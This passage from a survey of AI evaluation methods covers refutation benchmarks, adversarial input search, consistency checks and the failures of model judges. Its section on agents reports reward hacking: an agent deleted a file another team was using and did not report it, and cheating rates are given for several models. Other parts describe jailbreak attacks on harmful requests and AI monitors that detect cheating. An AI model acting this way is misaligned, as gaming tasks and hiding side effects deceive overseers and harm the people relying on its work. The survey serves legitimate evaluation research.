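All the questions that failed the gate came from the four weaker models. GPT-3.5 produced a valid question in only 8 of the 44 areas, even with five attempts per area, while the four strongest models did so in all 44.

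The human work took about 90 hours. The adjudicators had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science, and could use any tool, including language models. They decided 186 claims, including those from disputes over questions, earlier attempts and preliminary experiments. If the 90 hours cover all 186, each took about half an hour on average. The models cost about $3,300.

In total, 1,226 answers survived, 1,201 of them because the author raised no objection. The formal definition allows for a set of critics, but in this experiment only one model could challenge each answer, and sometimes that model was as weak as GPT-3.5. How strongly survival supports an answer depends on how often such critics overlook errors.

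The ratings predict new results. When Marro and colleagues fitted the model to four-fifths of the questions, they correctly predicted 92.2% of the outcomes on the rest. Predictions based only on how often answers survive overall were right 64.6% of the time. Changing the prompts in a smaller rerun made little difference to the ranking.

They also compared the β ratings with the models' scores on three mathematics competitions. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.85 for AIME 2025, 0.83 for BRUMO 2025 and 0.82 for HMMT February 2025.

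These figures are good evidence that the method can tell strong models from weak ones, but weak evidence that it can rank models of similar strength. The four strongest models scored between 82% and 98% on the competitions, and the other four between 1% and 28%. A ranking that put the first four above the other four, but ordered the models within each group at random, would have a rank correlation of 0.76 on average.

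### Why test the method against answer keys?

All three competitions have answer keys, and Marro and colleagues used them to validate a method meant to replace such keys. They think the method is still needed because they expect answer keys to stop working for the strongest models. They call this situation the post-comprehension regime, in which people can no longer write questions that are hard enough, supply or verify the answers, assess whole solutions, or tell a hard question from an ambiguous one.

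Proponents of refutation point to the history of mathematics benchmarks. Models took about three years to pass 90% on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. FrontierMath, released in November 2024, has problems that take experts hours or days to solve, and research mathematicians reportedly spent months writing a few hundred of them. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 40.7% of the problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers.

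Comparing a new method with answer keys makes sense while people can still write them. But the result has to carry over to questions too hard for people to answer, and the experiment included none that clearly were. For example, one question, written by Claude 4.5 Opus, asked for the singular points and genus of the curve y³ = x⁵ − x⁴, a textbook exercise for graduate students. The four strongest models tested answered 97% to 99% of the questions correctly, as judged by GPT-5.4, a stronger model that Marro and colleagues used as a stand-in for the truth. The method has not yet been shown to separate such models on questions they often get wrong.

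To simulate adjudicators who lack the knowledge to judge the disputes, Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. Even GPT-3.5, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly, produced almost the same ranking as people did. This is encouraging, but people had decided only 44 of the disputes over answers, so replacing them could hardly have changed the ranking much.

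Formal proof is an alternative in mathematics. A model writes its proof in a language that a program such as Lean can check, so no critic is needed. Marro and colleagues object that many tasks are hard to formalise, that the formal statement may not match the intended question, and that people would have to trust the AI if its proof were too long to read. The last objection is wrong, because Lean checks every step no matter who wrote it. People only have to trust Lean and read the statement it proved. The other two are stronger, particularly outside mathematics, where most answers have no formal version.

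### Letting a program search for the counterexample

For some claims, a program can replace both the critic and the adjudicator. One example is the false claim that the product of two convex functions is always convex. (A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.) A program can test points on the products of pairs of simple functions. The product of x² and (x − 1)² is 0 at x = 0 and at x = 1 but 1/16 halfway between them, which is above the line. The calculation that finds this counterexample also proves it valid, so no adjudicator is needed.

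*CRAFT* (2026) uses this approach for claims about machine learning and optimisation. A language model first judges whether a claim is true, false or uncertain, and explains why. A program then searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, it shows it to the model, which can correct its verdict or repair the claim. The program then tests any repaired claim the same way. On 50 claims, this feedback made some of the seven models tested more accurate and none less accurate. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went from 39 correct verdicts to 47.

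In *CRAFT*, an unsuccessful search can also prompt a model to reconsider a claim that it wrongly called false. But an unsuccessful search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a program that looks in the wrong places will find nothing wrong with a false claim. *CRAFT* reports that the quality of the search determines how reliable the feedback is.

A program can also check counterexamples that a model proposes. *ClaimScope* (2026) contains 33 valid and 39 invalid mathematical claims. For an invalid claim, the model must submit a counterexample, and the program checks that it satisfies the claim's assumptions and recomputes the relevant expressions. For a valid claim, the model must submit none. A model that never submitted anything would handle all 33 valid claims correctly, so *ClaimScope* separately reports how many invalid claims a model refuted and how often it submitted a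 counterexample to a valid one. These figures correspond to the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

Checking by program is fast but sometimes wrong. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), each theorem has its own checking program, which takes a median of 132 milliseconds per decision. People reviewed 177 decisions and found 97.7% correct. A language model helps build these programs and can introduce mistakes. However, testers can audit a program once and then reuse it, whereas a judge can make a new mistake on every answer. The approach covers only claims that standard tools for algebra and logic can decide.

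### Errors that leave no witness

Refutation works only if somebody can point to the error in a wrong answer and somebody else can check that the error is real. Marro and colleagues use the term "witness-admitting" for subjects where this is possible, such as mathematics and computer science. They leave open whether their method could work for ethical reasoning, creative writing or policy analysis, and caution against overextending it.

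An error can be hard to find even in an argument made entirely of checkable steps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes obfuscated arguments, in which the opponent can do no better than guess which step is false. The method for counting primes would fail on such an argument, because it relies on an opponent who always knows which half is wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes some theoretical progress on this problem, presenting a protocol with guarantees that hold in the worst case, not just on average. The protocol covers only sufficiently stable problems, roughly those whose answer doesn't change when estimates of the individual steps are slightly off.

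A critic has little to attack in a short answer to a question with one correct answer. If a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, there are no steps to examine. The critic has to produce an atlas or another source, which amounts to looking up the reference answer. Claims that something exists are also hard to refute. To disprove "a study has found that coffee improves memory", a critic would have to search every study. The adjudicator can avoid this search by requiring the answer to cite the study, much as Critique-Resilient Benchmarking penalises obscure answers.

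When a task has many acceptable answers, a critic can point to ham in a vegetarian dinner plan, but can't prove in the same way that the plan is dull. If a summary leaves out an important finding, the critic can quote the missing sentence, but the adjudicator still has to decide whether it was important. A conclusion drawn from many weak pieces of evidence is also difficult to attack, because it can still hold after any one of them is refuted. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a critic can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

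On contested tasks, a critic can refute the factual claims in an answer but not its conclusion. If a model advises parents to read their fifteen-year-old's messages and cites an invented statistic, a critic can show that the statistic is invented, but no counterexample can refute the advice itself. If the model gave the same advice without citing any facts, the critic would have nothing to check.

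## The case for searching for inputs that make a model fail

Neither an answer key nor a critic can reveal a mistake on a question that the test leaves out. Supporters of stress tests therefore want testers to search for questions that make a model fail.

People who favor searching for failures object to fixed benchmarks mainly because an average hides where a model fails. If 10 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions involve converting a drug dose from one unit to another, and a model gets all 10 wrong, its score falls by one percentage point, which is about the standard error at a score of 90%. Somebody comparing overall scores wouldn't notice this failure, which a hospital would want to know about.

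Rare failures may not appear in a random sample of questions. If a model fails on one in every thousand questions that people ask it, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance (0.999⁴⁰⁰) of containing no failures. If people ask the model a million questions a day, it fails about a thousand times a day.

The argument is even stronger for misuse. People who want a chatbot's help with a crime reword the request until something works, so a test that does the same is closer to real use than one that makes each request once.

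### Early adversarial tests

In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding one sentence to a passage could mislead the reading comprehension models of the time, which answered questions by selecting a phrase from a short passage. The added sentence came at the end and resembled the question but didn't answer it. If the question was about a quarterback in a certain Super Bowl, the new sentence might mention a different quarterback in an invented "Champ Bowl". The correct answer stayed the same, so the original answer key still applied. Across 16 published models, the average score fell from 75% to 36%. The same line of research produced HANS, a 2019 test set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts give wrong answers.

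In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues had the makers of ten datasets edit their own test questions, usually just enough to change the right answer. An editor might change "hardly a dull scene" in a film review to "hardly a bright scene", which turns praise into criticism. A model that relies on the rest of the review will get one version right and the other wrong. Scores fell by up to 25% on some datasets. Gardner and colleagues also counted how often a model got every version of a question right, a stricter measure than average accuracy.

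CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published the same year, borrows from software testing. Testers list the abilities a model should have, such as handling negation, and write many small tests for each. Some of these tests need no answer key. For example, if a tester changes "Leeds" to "York" in a complaint about a hotel, a program that rates the writer's mood should give both versions the same rating.

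Other researchers asked people to write questions that would fool a live model. For Adversarial NLI (2020), annotators read a passage and tried to write a sentence whose relation to the passage the model would misclassify. They saw the model's answer at once and could try again. Other people then confirmed that the error was the model's and not the annotator's. The researchers trained a stronger model, partly on these sentences, and repeated the process for a total of three rounds. Dynabench, a website that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, opened this kind of contest to the public for several tasks, including question answering and hate speech detection.

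Such contests still take place. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google is offering $50,000 in prizes over three weeks for tasks that leading models still fail. But people write questions slowly, and each new model needs a new set, so researchers have tried to automate the search.

### A language model as the attacker

*Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) describes Adaptive Evaluations, a method in which a language model called the evaluator agent writes the questions. The agent starts from an existing dataset, usually multiple choice, and works in a loop.

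1. The target model answers the dataset's questions, and the testers save its answers and its written reasoning.
2. The agent receives a sample of these questions, marked right or wrong, along with the target's reasoning.
3. The agent writes down a guess about what the target is bad at, and then a new question to test that guess.
4. A strong judge model checks whether the question is correct, relevant and difficult, and rejects 40% to 70% of proposals. A program rejects another 20% to 50% because they are too similar to earlier questions.
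5. The target answers the questions that remain. The agent uses the results to revise its guess and writes more questions.

The guesses are useful in themselves because people can read them. For instance, the agent found that GPT-4o-mini had trouble with long contract clauses containing several exceptions and conditions.

Brown and colleagues tested what each part of the loop contributes. On merger agreements, an agent wrote significantly harder questions when it knew which ones the target had got wrong than when it saw a random selection without results. Seeing the target's reasoning helped further, though not on questions about common misconceptions. On forecasting questions, the targets' answers contradicted one another about twice as badly as on the fixed dataset, as measured by a score explained below.

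They also tried to get models to comply with harmful requests. Reusing attacks that had worked on similar requests raised the success rate by 17% over a random baseline and by 40% over PAIR, an older method that rewrites a prompt using a judge's feedback. This experiment used only 30 requests, so the gain over the random baseline was about five requests at most.

How much a search finds depends on the attacker as well as the target, so a model may look robust only because the attacker was weak. GPT-4o's average inconsistency score in forecasting was 0.33 with Llama-3.1 70B as the attacking agent and 0.62 with DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

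An automated attacker can also appear to succeed by writing a bad question. Brown and colleagues had 20 people check 20 generated questions, and the majority agreed with the judge on all of them, but with so few questions the judge's true error rate could still be as high as 14%. One of their published examples is about the shape of a falling raindrop. The options include "shaped like a hamburger bun", which is right for larger drops, and "have different shapes", which is also true because the smallest drops are round. A model could therefore be marked wrong for a defensible choice.

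### Searching near earlier errors

Models' errors tend to cluster. A model that gets the date of one medieval siege wrong will probably get others wrong too. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, use this to find gaps in factual knowledge. Their method, stochastic error ascent, searches 28.8 million paragraphs of Wikipedia for a set S on which the model's error rate is as high as possible,

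T(S) = wrong answers to questions about S / all questions about S,

while the cost of the questions stays within a fixed budget. Testing every paragraph would cost far too much, so the program builds up S in rounds.

1. It picks 40 paragraphs at random from across Wikipedia's main categories.
2. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, with answers, and rewords them so that one awkward phrasing doesn't look like a gap in knowledge. Each paragraph gets 25 questions, including the reworded ones.
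3. The target model answers them. If it gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error", and the program removes it from the pool to avoid picking it again.
4. The program finds the 50 paragraphs closest in meaning to each source error and draws 40 from all of these at random for the next round.
5. It keeps track of which source error led to which paragraphs. If the paragraphs that it reached from a source error have an average error rate below 50%, it stops searching around that one.
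6. It returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the target fails on a paragraph about a siege, and the search then reaches three similar paragraphs with error rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. The average is 30%, so the program stops asking about sieges and uses its remaining questions on other subjects.

Song and colleagues compared the method with AutoBencher, which also builds difficult tests from Wikipedia. With the same number of questions from each, eight models on average got 38% of the method's questions wrong and 30% of AutoBencher's. Song and colleagues also report finding 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, in which a model invents tasks from its own knowledge. This ratio means little because it compares paragraphs for one method with failed tasks for the other.

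The best evidence that the search works is a comparison with random selection. When Song and colleagues replaced only steps 4 and 5 with random picks, the error rates of four models barely rose over 20 rounds. With the search, the error rates rose steeply at first and then levelled off. Writing the 20,000 questions for one model cost about $30.

Many of the weaknesses are specific to one model. On the questions found by probing GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 70B beat GPT-4o by 66.5% to 60.3%. On those found by probing Llama, GPT-4o beat Llama by 55.9% to 53.1%. It is unclear whether such figures can be read as failure rates, because the search favours questions that the model gets wrong.

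### How a search recognises a failure

A search through thousands of inputs needs a quick way to tell when an output is wrong. Stochastic error ascent takes its reference answers from Wikipedia. Five students checked 1,000 of these answers, which GPT-4o produced, against the Wikipedia paragraphs and found all of them correct. This shows that the reference answers agree with Wikipedia, which is usually good enough, but where Wikipedia is wrong, a model's correct answer would be marked as an error.

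Reference answers work best for questions with a single right answer, and a search that relies on them can end up discarding all other questions. For *See What LLMs Cannot Answer*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 describe what 189 failures had in common and write 2,400 new questions of the same kinds. They dropped 565 of these, some because they did not fit the intended pattern and others because their answers were too open-ended to score. One of the open-ended questions asked for the names of two centres at Stanford University in alphabetical order, which has many right answers. Annotators wrote reference answers for the remaining 1,835 questions, and GPT-4 got 45% of them right.

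A search for failures doesn't need a reference answer if it checks a relation that must hold between several outputs. For example, if a model gives a party a 70% chance of winning an election and a 40% chance of not winning it, the probabilities add up to 110%, so we know before the election that at least one forecast is wrong.

Brown and colleagues use a similar check on forecasts. One of their generated questions is whether misinformation on social media will fall by more than 15% by 2030, given that Facebook introduces fact-checking. The tester asks the model for the probability that Facebook introduces fact-checking, the probability that misinformation falls by that much if Facebook does so, and the probability that both happen. By the rules of probability, the product of the first two must equal the third.

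Suppose the model answers 50%, 60% and 45%. The first two answers imply a 30% chance of both events, but the model said 45%. Brown and colleagues turn this gap into a score:

v = |ab − c| / √(ab(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) + c(1 − c) + β).

Here β is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The rest of the denominator allows for noise. If a forecast of p fluctuates like a proportion p in a random sample, with a variance proportional to p(1 − p), then the expression under the root is roughly proportional to the variance of ab − c. In the example, the gap is 0.15, the expression is about 0.40 and v is 0.24. If the model had answered 10%, 20% and 17%, the gap would still be 0.15, but v would be 0.39. Forecasts near zero should fluctuate less, so the same gap is less likely to be due to noise.

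The three answers together are a witness that anyone with a calculator can check without knowing anything about social media. They don't show which of the three is wrong, and passing the check proves little. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance to every event and to its negation is consistent on each pair without knowing anything about the events. However, Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores on their check were among the most strongly correlated with forecasters' accuracy.

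The same idea applies to other text, but the relation has to suit the task. If a question has only one right answer and a model gives incompatible answers to two wordings of it, at least one answer must be wrong. If a task has many good answers, such as planning a dinner, two different plans don't show that either is bad, so the tester needs a property that every good plan shares. If people disagree about what a good answer is, the relation may be disputed too. For example, a tester could ask whether parents should read a fifteen-year-old's messages, once about a son and once about a daughter. Different advice would suggest a double standard, but some people would say that the difference between a son and a daughter matters here, and they would reject the check.

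### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The search for failures doesn't have to lead to obscure questions. Google's *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), has 544 questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. (The answer is four.)

Kelly and colleagues began with failures that people had shared on social media, sorted them by the skill involved and wrote new questions for each skill. They ran each question four times on each of five models from spring 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple, that ordinary people could do it, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The last rule makes the test easy to explain, but it favours embarrassing mistakes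 over harmful ones.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes an exam whose questions come in groups of four, with one original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants, the same five averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

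Given four tries, these five models solved all the groups, so their failures came from inconsistency, not a missing ability. The weakest of the 18 models scored 80 points higher when one success in several tries was enough than when it had to succeed every time. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where extra reasoning time helped much less than it did on text.

Small error rates add up in automated work. If mistakes fall at random, a model with a single-try score of 97% will get through 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time. In practice, errors often cluster on certain inputs. Testing variants and repeats can show whether a model fails occasionally on all inputs or repeatedly on a few, which an average over single tries can't.

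Like HANS, *Humanity's First Exam* uses questions chosen to make models fail but grades the replies against reference answers. Google has published about a fifth of the questions.

### Tempting agents to cheat

Some failures lie in how a model acts, which no reference answer describes. An agent, a model that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, may reach the requested result in an unacceptable way. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker's reward hacking test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

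Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A program that checked only the free space would have passed the agent. Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scoring system and crossing boundaries the agent should respect.

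Models differ widely in how often they cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Chance can't explain a gap of more than 40 points, but it may explain part of the difference between Claude Opus 5.5, whose confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0% of runs.

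Such a score depends on what the testers count as cheating. Most people would object to an agent that rewrites its own test results, but deleting another team's file could be cheating or carelessness.

Testers also need a way to detect the cheating. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a language model as a monitor in its tests. The monitor reads the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions and labels any step that looks like cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it misses by running it on cheating that people had already identified. Because the monitor may miss some cheating, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. That is safe only if false alarms are rare, since each one raises the figure.

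Testers can detect cheating without a judge by planting opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to an existing set of coding tasks, and a program can detect when an agent takes one. Testers can also use this design to check whether a warning in the prompt prevents cheating, including kinds the warning doesn't mention. An agent that invents a shortcut nobody planted could still escape detection.

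## Which errors each method catches and misses

Suppose a test asks, "Is the product of two irrational numbers always irrational, and why?" (An irrational number is one that can't be written as a fraction of two whole numbers.) The key reads, "No, since √2 × √2 = 2." Three models reply:

- Answer A: "No, since π × (1/π) = 1."
- Answer B: "No, since √2 × √2 = 2. The square root of every whole number is irrational."
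- Answer C: "No."

Answer A is correct but uses a different example from the reference answer. Answer B repeats the reference answer and adds a false claim. Answer C doesn't give a reason, which the question required.

| | Matching the conclusion only | Matching the conclusion and the reason | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer A** | Passes | May fail | Passes |
| **Answer B** | Passes | Passes | Fails |
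| **Answer C** | Passes | Fails | Passes, unless the rules require a reason |

A matcher that compares reasons may reject A because π appears nowhere in the key, but it will accept B because B contains everything in the key. A critic can refute B with the witness √4 = 2. Against A, the critic might claim that 1/π is rational, but the adjudicator can quickly dismiss this because if 1/π were p/q, π would be q/p. Answer C contains nothing false, so the critic can only object that the reason is missing.

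Whether B should fail depends on the purpose of the test. B shows that the model can answer the question, but a student who trusted the whole reply would learn something false. A search over inputs could turn the false claim into a new question, such as "Is √9 irrational?" If the model answers yes, even a simple answer key will catch the mistake.

### Eight problems and three methods

The table below extends the comparison. M marks a verdict based on measurements, and R marks one based on reasoning alone. The last column describes what a search over inputs adds to each grading method.

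| Problem | Matching with a key | Critique of the answer | Search over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusion | Catches nearly all (M) | Catches some, depending on the critic (M) | Finds more cases (M) |
| Right conclusion by invalid steps | Misses it when comparing only conclusions (M) | Catches some (M) | May expose it by changing the question (R) |
| False detail beside a correct core | Often misses it (R) | Catches some (M) | May expose it by asking about the detail (R) |
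| Omission | Catches many if the grader checks each item in the key (M) | Mostly misses it (M) | Adds little (R) |
| Valid answer absent from the key | Often rejects it (M) | Accepts it if the adjudicator is sound (R) | Reports a false failure if the grader relies on the key (R) |
| Ill-posed question | Misses it if the key assumes a normal answer (R) | Catches some if the critic may attack the question (M) | Can test whether models notice planted flaws (M) |
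| Instability under rewording | Misses it (R) | Misses it (R) | Catches it (M) |
| Rare failure outside the sample | Misses it (R) | Misses it (R) | Finds some (M) |

Many of the critique measurements come from judges that looked for errors without having to produce a witness. A critic that must produce one may do better or worse.

### Correct answers that differ from the key

Comparing an answer with a reference answer rarely lets a wrong conclusion through, but it can reject many correct answers. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors on questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. GPT-4o answered the questions and judged each of its answers against the official one. Two of the researchers also rated GPT-4o's answers, using the official answers and the relevant laws.

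| | Judge rejected | Judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans called it wrong** | 27.1% | 0.9% |
| **Humans called it right** | 10.8% | 61.2% |

The judge agreed with the humans on 88.3% of answers. It flagged 97% of the answers the humans marked wrong (27.1 out of 28.0) and 15% of those they marked correct (10.8 out of 72.0). It therefore put GPT-4o's accuracy at 62.1%, about ten points below the humans' figure. Cohen's κ works out at 0.74 between the judge and the humans, compared with 0.88 between the two humans.

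Most wrong rejections occurred when the official answer was short and GPT-4o gave more specific details. The judge was prompted to pass an answer if it was factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", but it seems to have treated extra details as departures from the official answer. The few answers it wrongly passed tended to be generic and leave out something essential, such as the ministry responsible.

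The same imbalance appears outside law. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge with reference answers wrongly passed 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. The researchers also collected 26 answers that an existing dataset labelled incorrect but their annotators found factually correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges that saw retrieved facts instead gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. Matching the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but answers that don't match are worth checking further.

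Programs that compare answers by fixed rules can reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such programs, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. Most of the correct ones differed from the reference only in language, formatting or notation. The audit also found that one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

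An incomplete reference can also make a grader miss errors it would otherwise catch. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. Some also saw a record of replacements, but Shah and colleagues had deleted half its entries, so it listed some replaced documents as still in force.

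On the 24 wrong answers whose entry was missing from the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 without the record and only 1 with it. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. When warned that the record was incomplete, these three judges again caught most of the errors they had missed, but they also went back to raising false alarms about documents that had been updated, not replaced.

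### Right conclusions from invalid steps

Comparing a model's answer with a reference that contains only the final answer can miss faulty reasoning that leads to the right result. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges graded 5,062 mathematical proofs by language models. On one set of competition problems with numerical or other short answers, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had similar final-answer accuracy, but only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a valid proof, a notably lower share than for the other two models.

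Some tests now grade the steps as well. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) counts a solution as correct only if it passes five judges. One checks the final answer, and each of the other four checks the steps for a common type of flaw. A model can score well on final answers but poorly overall.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai et al., 2026) looked for correct answers that models had reached by guessing, searching or fitting a remembered formula instead of deriving the result. A panel of language models labelled 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The share of correct answers that involved such a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. The panel flagged 2.2% of all solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection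 of very hard questions.

Refutation tests whether an answer is sound, so it can miss a shortcut that avoids the skill the test makers had in mind. Ren and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until six of them gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation, so the multiplication proves the answer correct, and a critic trying to refute it would find nothing wrong.

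The panel also makes mistakes. Compared with expert labels, it caught 61% of shortcuts and flagged 17% of legitimate solutions. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel missed more shortcuts than it invented. That was true of the sample that the experts labelled, in which 35% of solutions were shortcuts. If h is the true share of shortcuts, the panel will flag

0.61h + 0.17(1 − h)

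of solutions on average. This is more than h whenever h is below about 30%, so the same error rates would exaggerate the problem where shortcuts are less common. The false alarm rate must be much lower on easy problems, where the panel flagged only 2.2% of everything.

An experiment that doesn't depend only on counts of shortcuts supports the main finding. Ren and colleagues told three strong models to derive their answers or admit that they couldn't. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the questions. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

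A grader that reads the whole proof has to judge how serious each gap is, which is difficult. Under the grading prompt in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a proof with a sound core and small gaps gets 6 out of 7 points, but a fundamentally flawed one gets 0. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a model grader that often confused the two. When a proof relied on a false general claim, the grader tended to treat the claim as merely unjustified and give partial credit, even though the whole method failed. It also gave too much credit to proofs whose layout resembled the rubric.

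### Plausible but flawed clinical reasoning

Bad steps are much harder for judges to catch in medicine than in mathematics. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces UroReason, a test based on 40 real cases in paediatric urology. A small model, Qwen3-4B, recommended the next step for each patient and explained its reasoning. Two physicians labelled the 305 segments of these explanations as correct, incorrect, inconclusive or partly true. Kohli and colleagues treated segments with any of the last three labels as problematic, and had eight other models judge each segment without a reference answer.

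The paper reports a "specificity" between 0.04 and 0.41. Because it treats trustworthy segments as the positive class, this is the catch rate, meaning the judges flagged 4% to 41% of problematic segments. One judge in the full results reached 43%. The false alarm rate is one minus the paper's "sensitivity". In medical testing, by contrast, specificity is usually the share of healthy people whom a test clears, which is one minus the false alarm rate.

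| Judge | Catch rate, medicine | False alarm rate, medicine | Catch rate, mathematics | False alarm rate, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 43.4% | 18.1% | 85.7% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.7% | 10.0% | 45.6% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.3% | 6.9% | 70.0% | 25.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 22.8% | 1.2% | 36.5% | 2.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.7% | 5.0% | 53.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 15.2% | 2.5% | 22.2% | 1.1% |
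| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | 2.5% | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.1% | 4.4% | 30.6% | 3.0% |

The mathematics figures come from 100 solutions to olympiad problems. Every judge had a lower catch rate in medicine. The published medical rates are consistent with a total of 145 problematic segments and 160 sound ones. If those totals are right, Qwen3-30B flagged 6 of the problematic segments and 7 of the sound ones, so its verdicts were essentially no help in telling them apart.

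For example, one explanation correctly noted that a patient had mildly enlarged veins in the scrotum and a narrowed urinary opening, with no sign of an emergency. It then recommended reassurance and no further imaging. The physician objected that the next step should include assessing the urine stream, considering a procedure to widen the opening and arranging follow-up imaging. Most of the explanation's observations were plausible, so a judge had no obvious false statement to flag.

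The low catch rates partly reflect the strict labels, which count a true but inconclusive remark as problematic. A judge that calls such a remark correct has therefore missed a problematic segment. All the explanations came from one small model, so these rates may not apply to the mistakes of stronger models.

Kohli and colleagues propose grading the segments differently. A language model only decides whether earlier segments support a later one, and a program accepts a segment if its chain of support reaches back to the case description. The method caught 51% to 64% of the problematic segments but also flagged 41% to 48% of the sound ones. The best version scored 0.577 on the paper's summary measure, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.560, but flagging segments by coin toss would score about 0.5. Claude's catch rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 31 percentage points, compared with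 at most 17 for the new method, so someone who has to review every flagged segment might well prefer Claude.

### What an answer leaves out

A false statement gives a critic something to quote, while an omission leaves nothing on the page. The difference can be put in logical terms. Let P(x) mean that x solves a problem and let C be the set of solutions that a model proposes. Checking the proposals establishes

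∀c ∈ C: P(c),

which means that every proposed solution works. A complete answer also requires

∀x: P(x) ⇒ x ∈ C,

which means that every solution appears among the proposals. For the equation x² = 2x, a model that answers only x = 2 satisfies the first condition but not the second, because 0 is also a solution. *Grading the Graders* (2026) reports a case with the same pattern. An automatic checker substituted the proposed value 2 into a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2, and passed it. When the researchers had the program solve the problem and compare the full sets, it found the omission.

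A critic can offer 0 as a witness here, since anyone can check that it solves the equation. But the critic has to find this missing solution on its own, and the task has to make clear that all solutions are required.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four small and medium-sized judge models worked solutions to school mathematics problems, with either a required step deleted or an invented fact added, and tested whether they could judge if the answer followed. The judges passed 78% to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. The largest judge flagged 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact, but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step and 2.0% of the unaltered ones.

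Some of these passes were reasonable, because the answer still follows if a reader can easily infer the deleted step. Madiraju's experiment shows that judges are insensitive to missing steps, but it doesn't measure how often they accept an argument that a missing step has made invalid.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied omissions that can matter more, in notes that AI systems write from recorded medical consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed in a single fact. The flawed note in each pair either lacked the fact or had an added or altered one. The judges also saw the consultation transcript.

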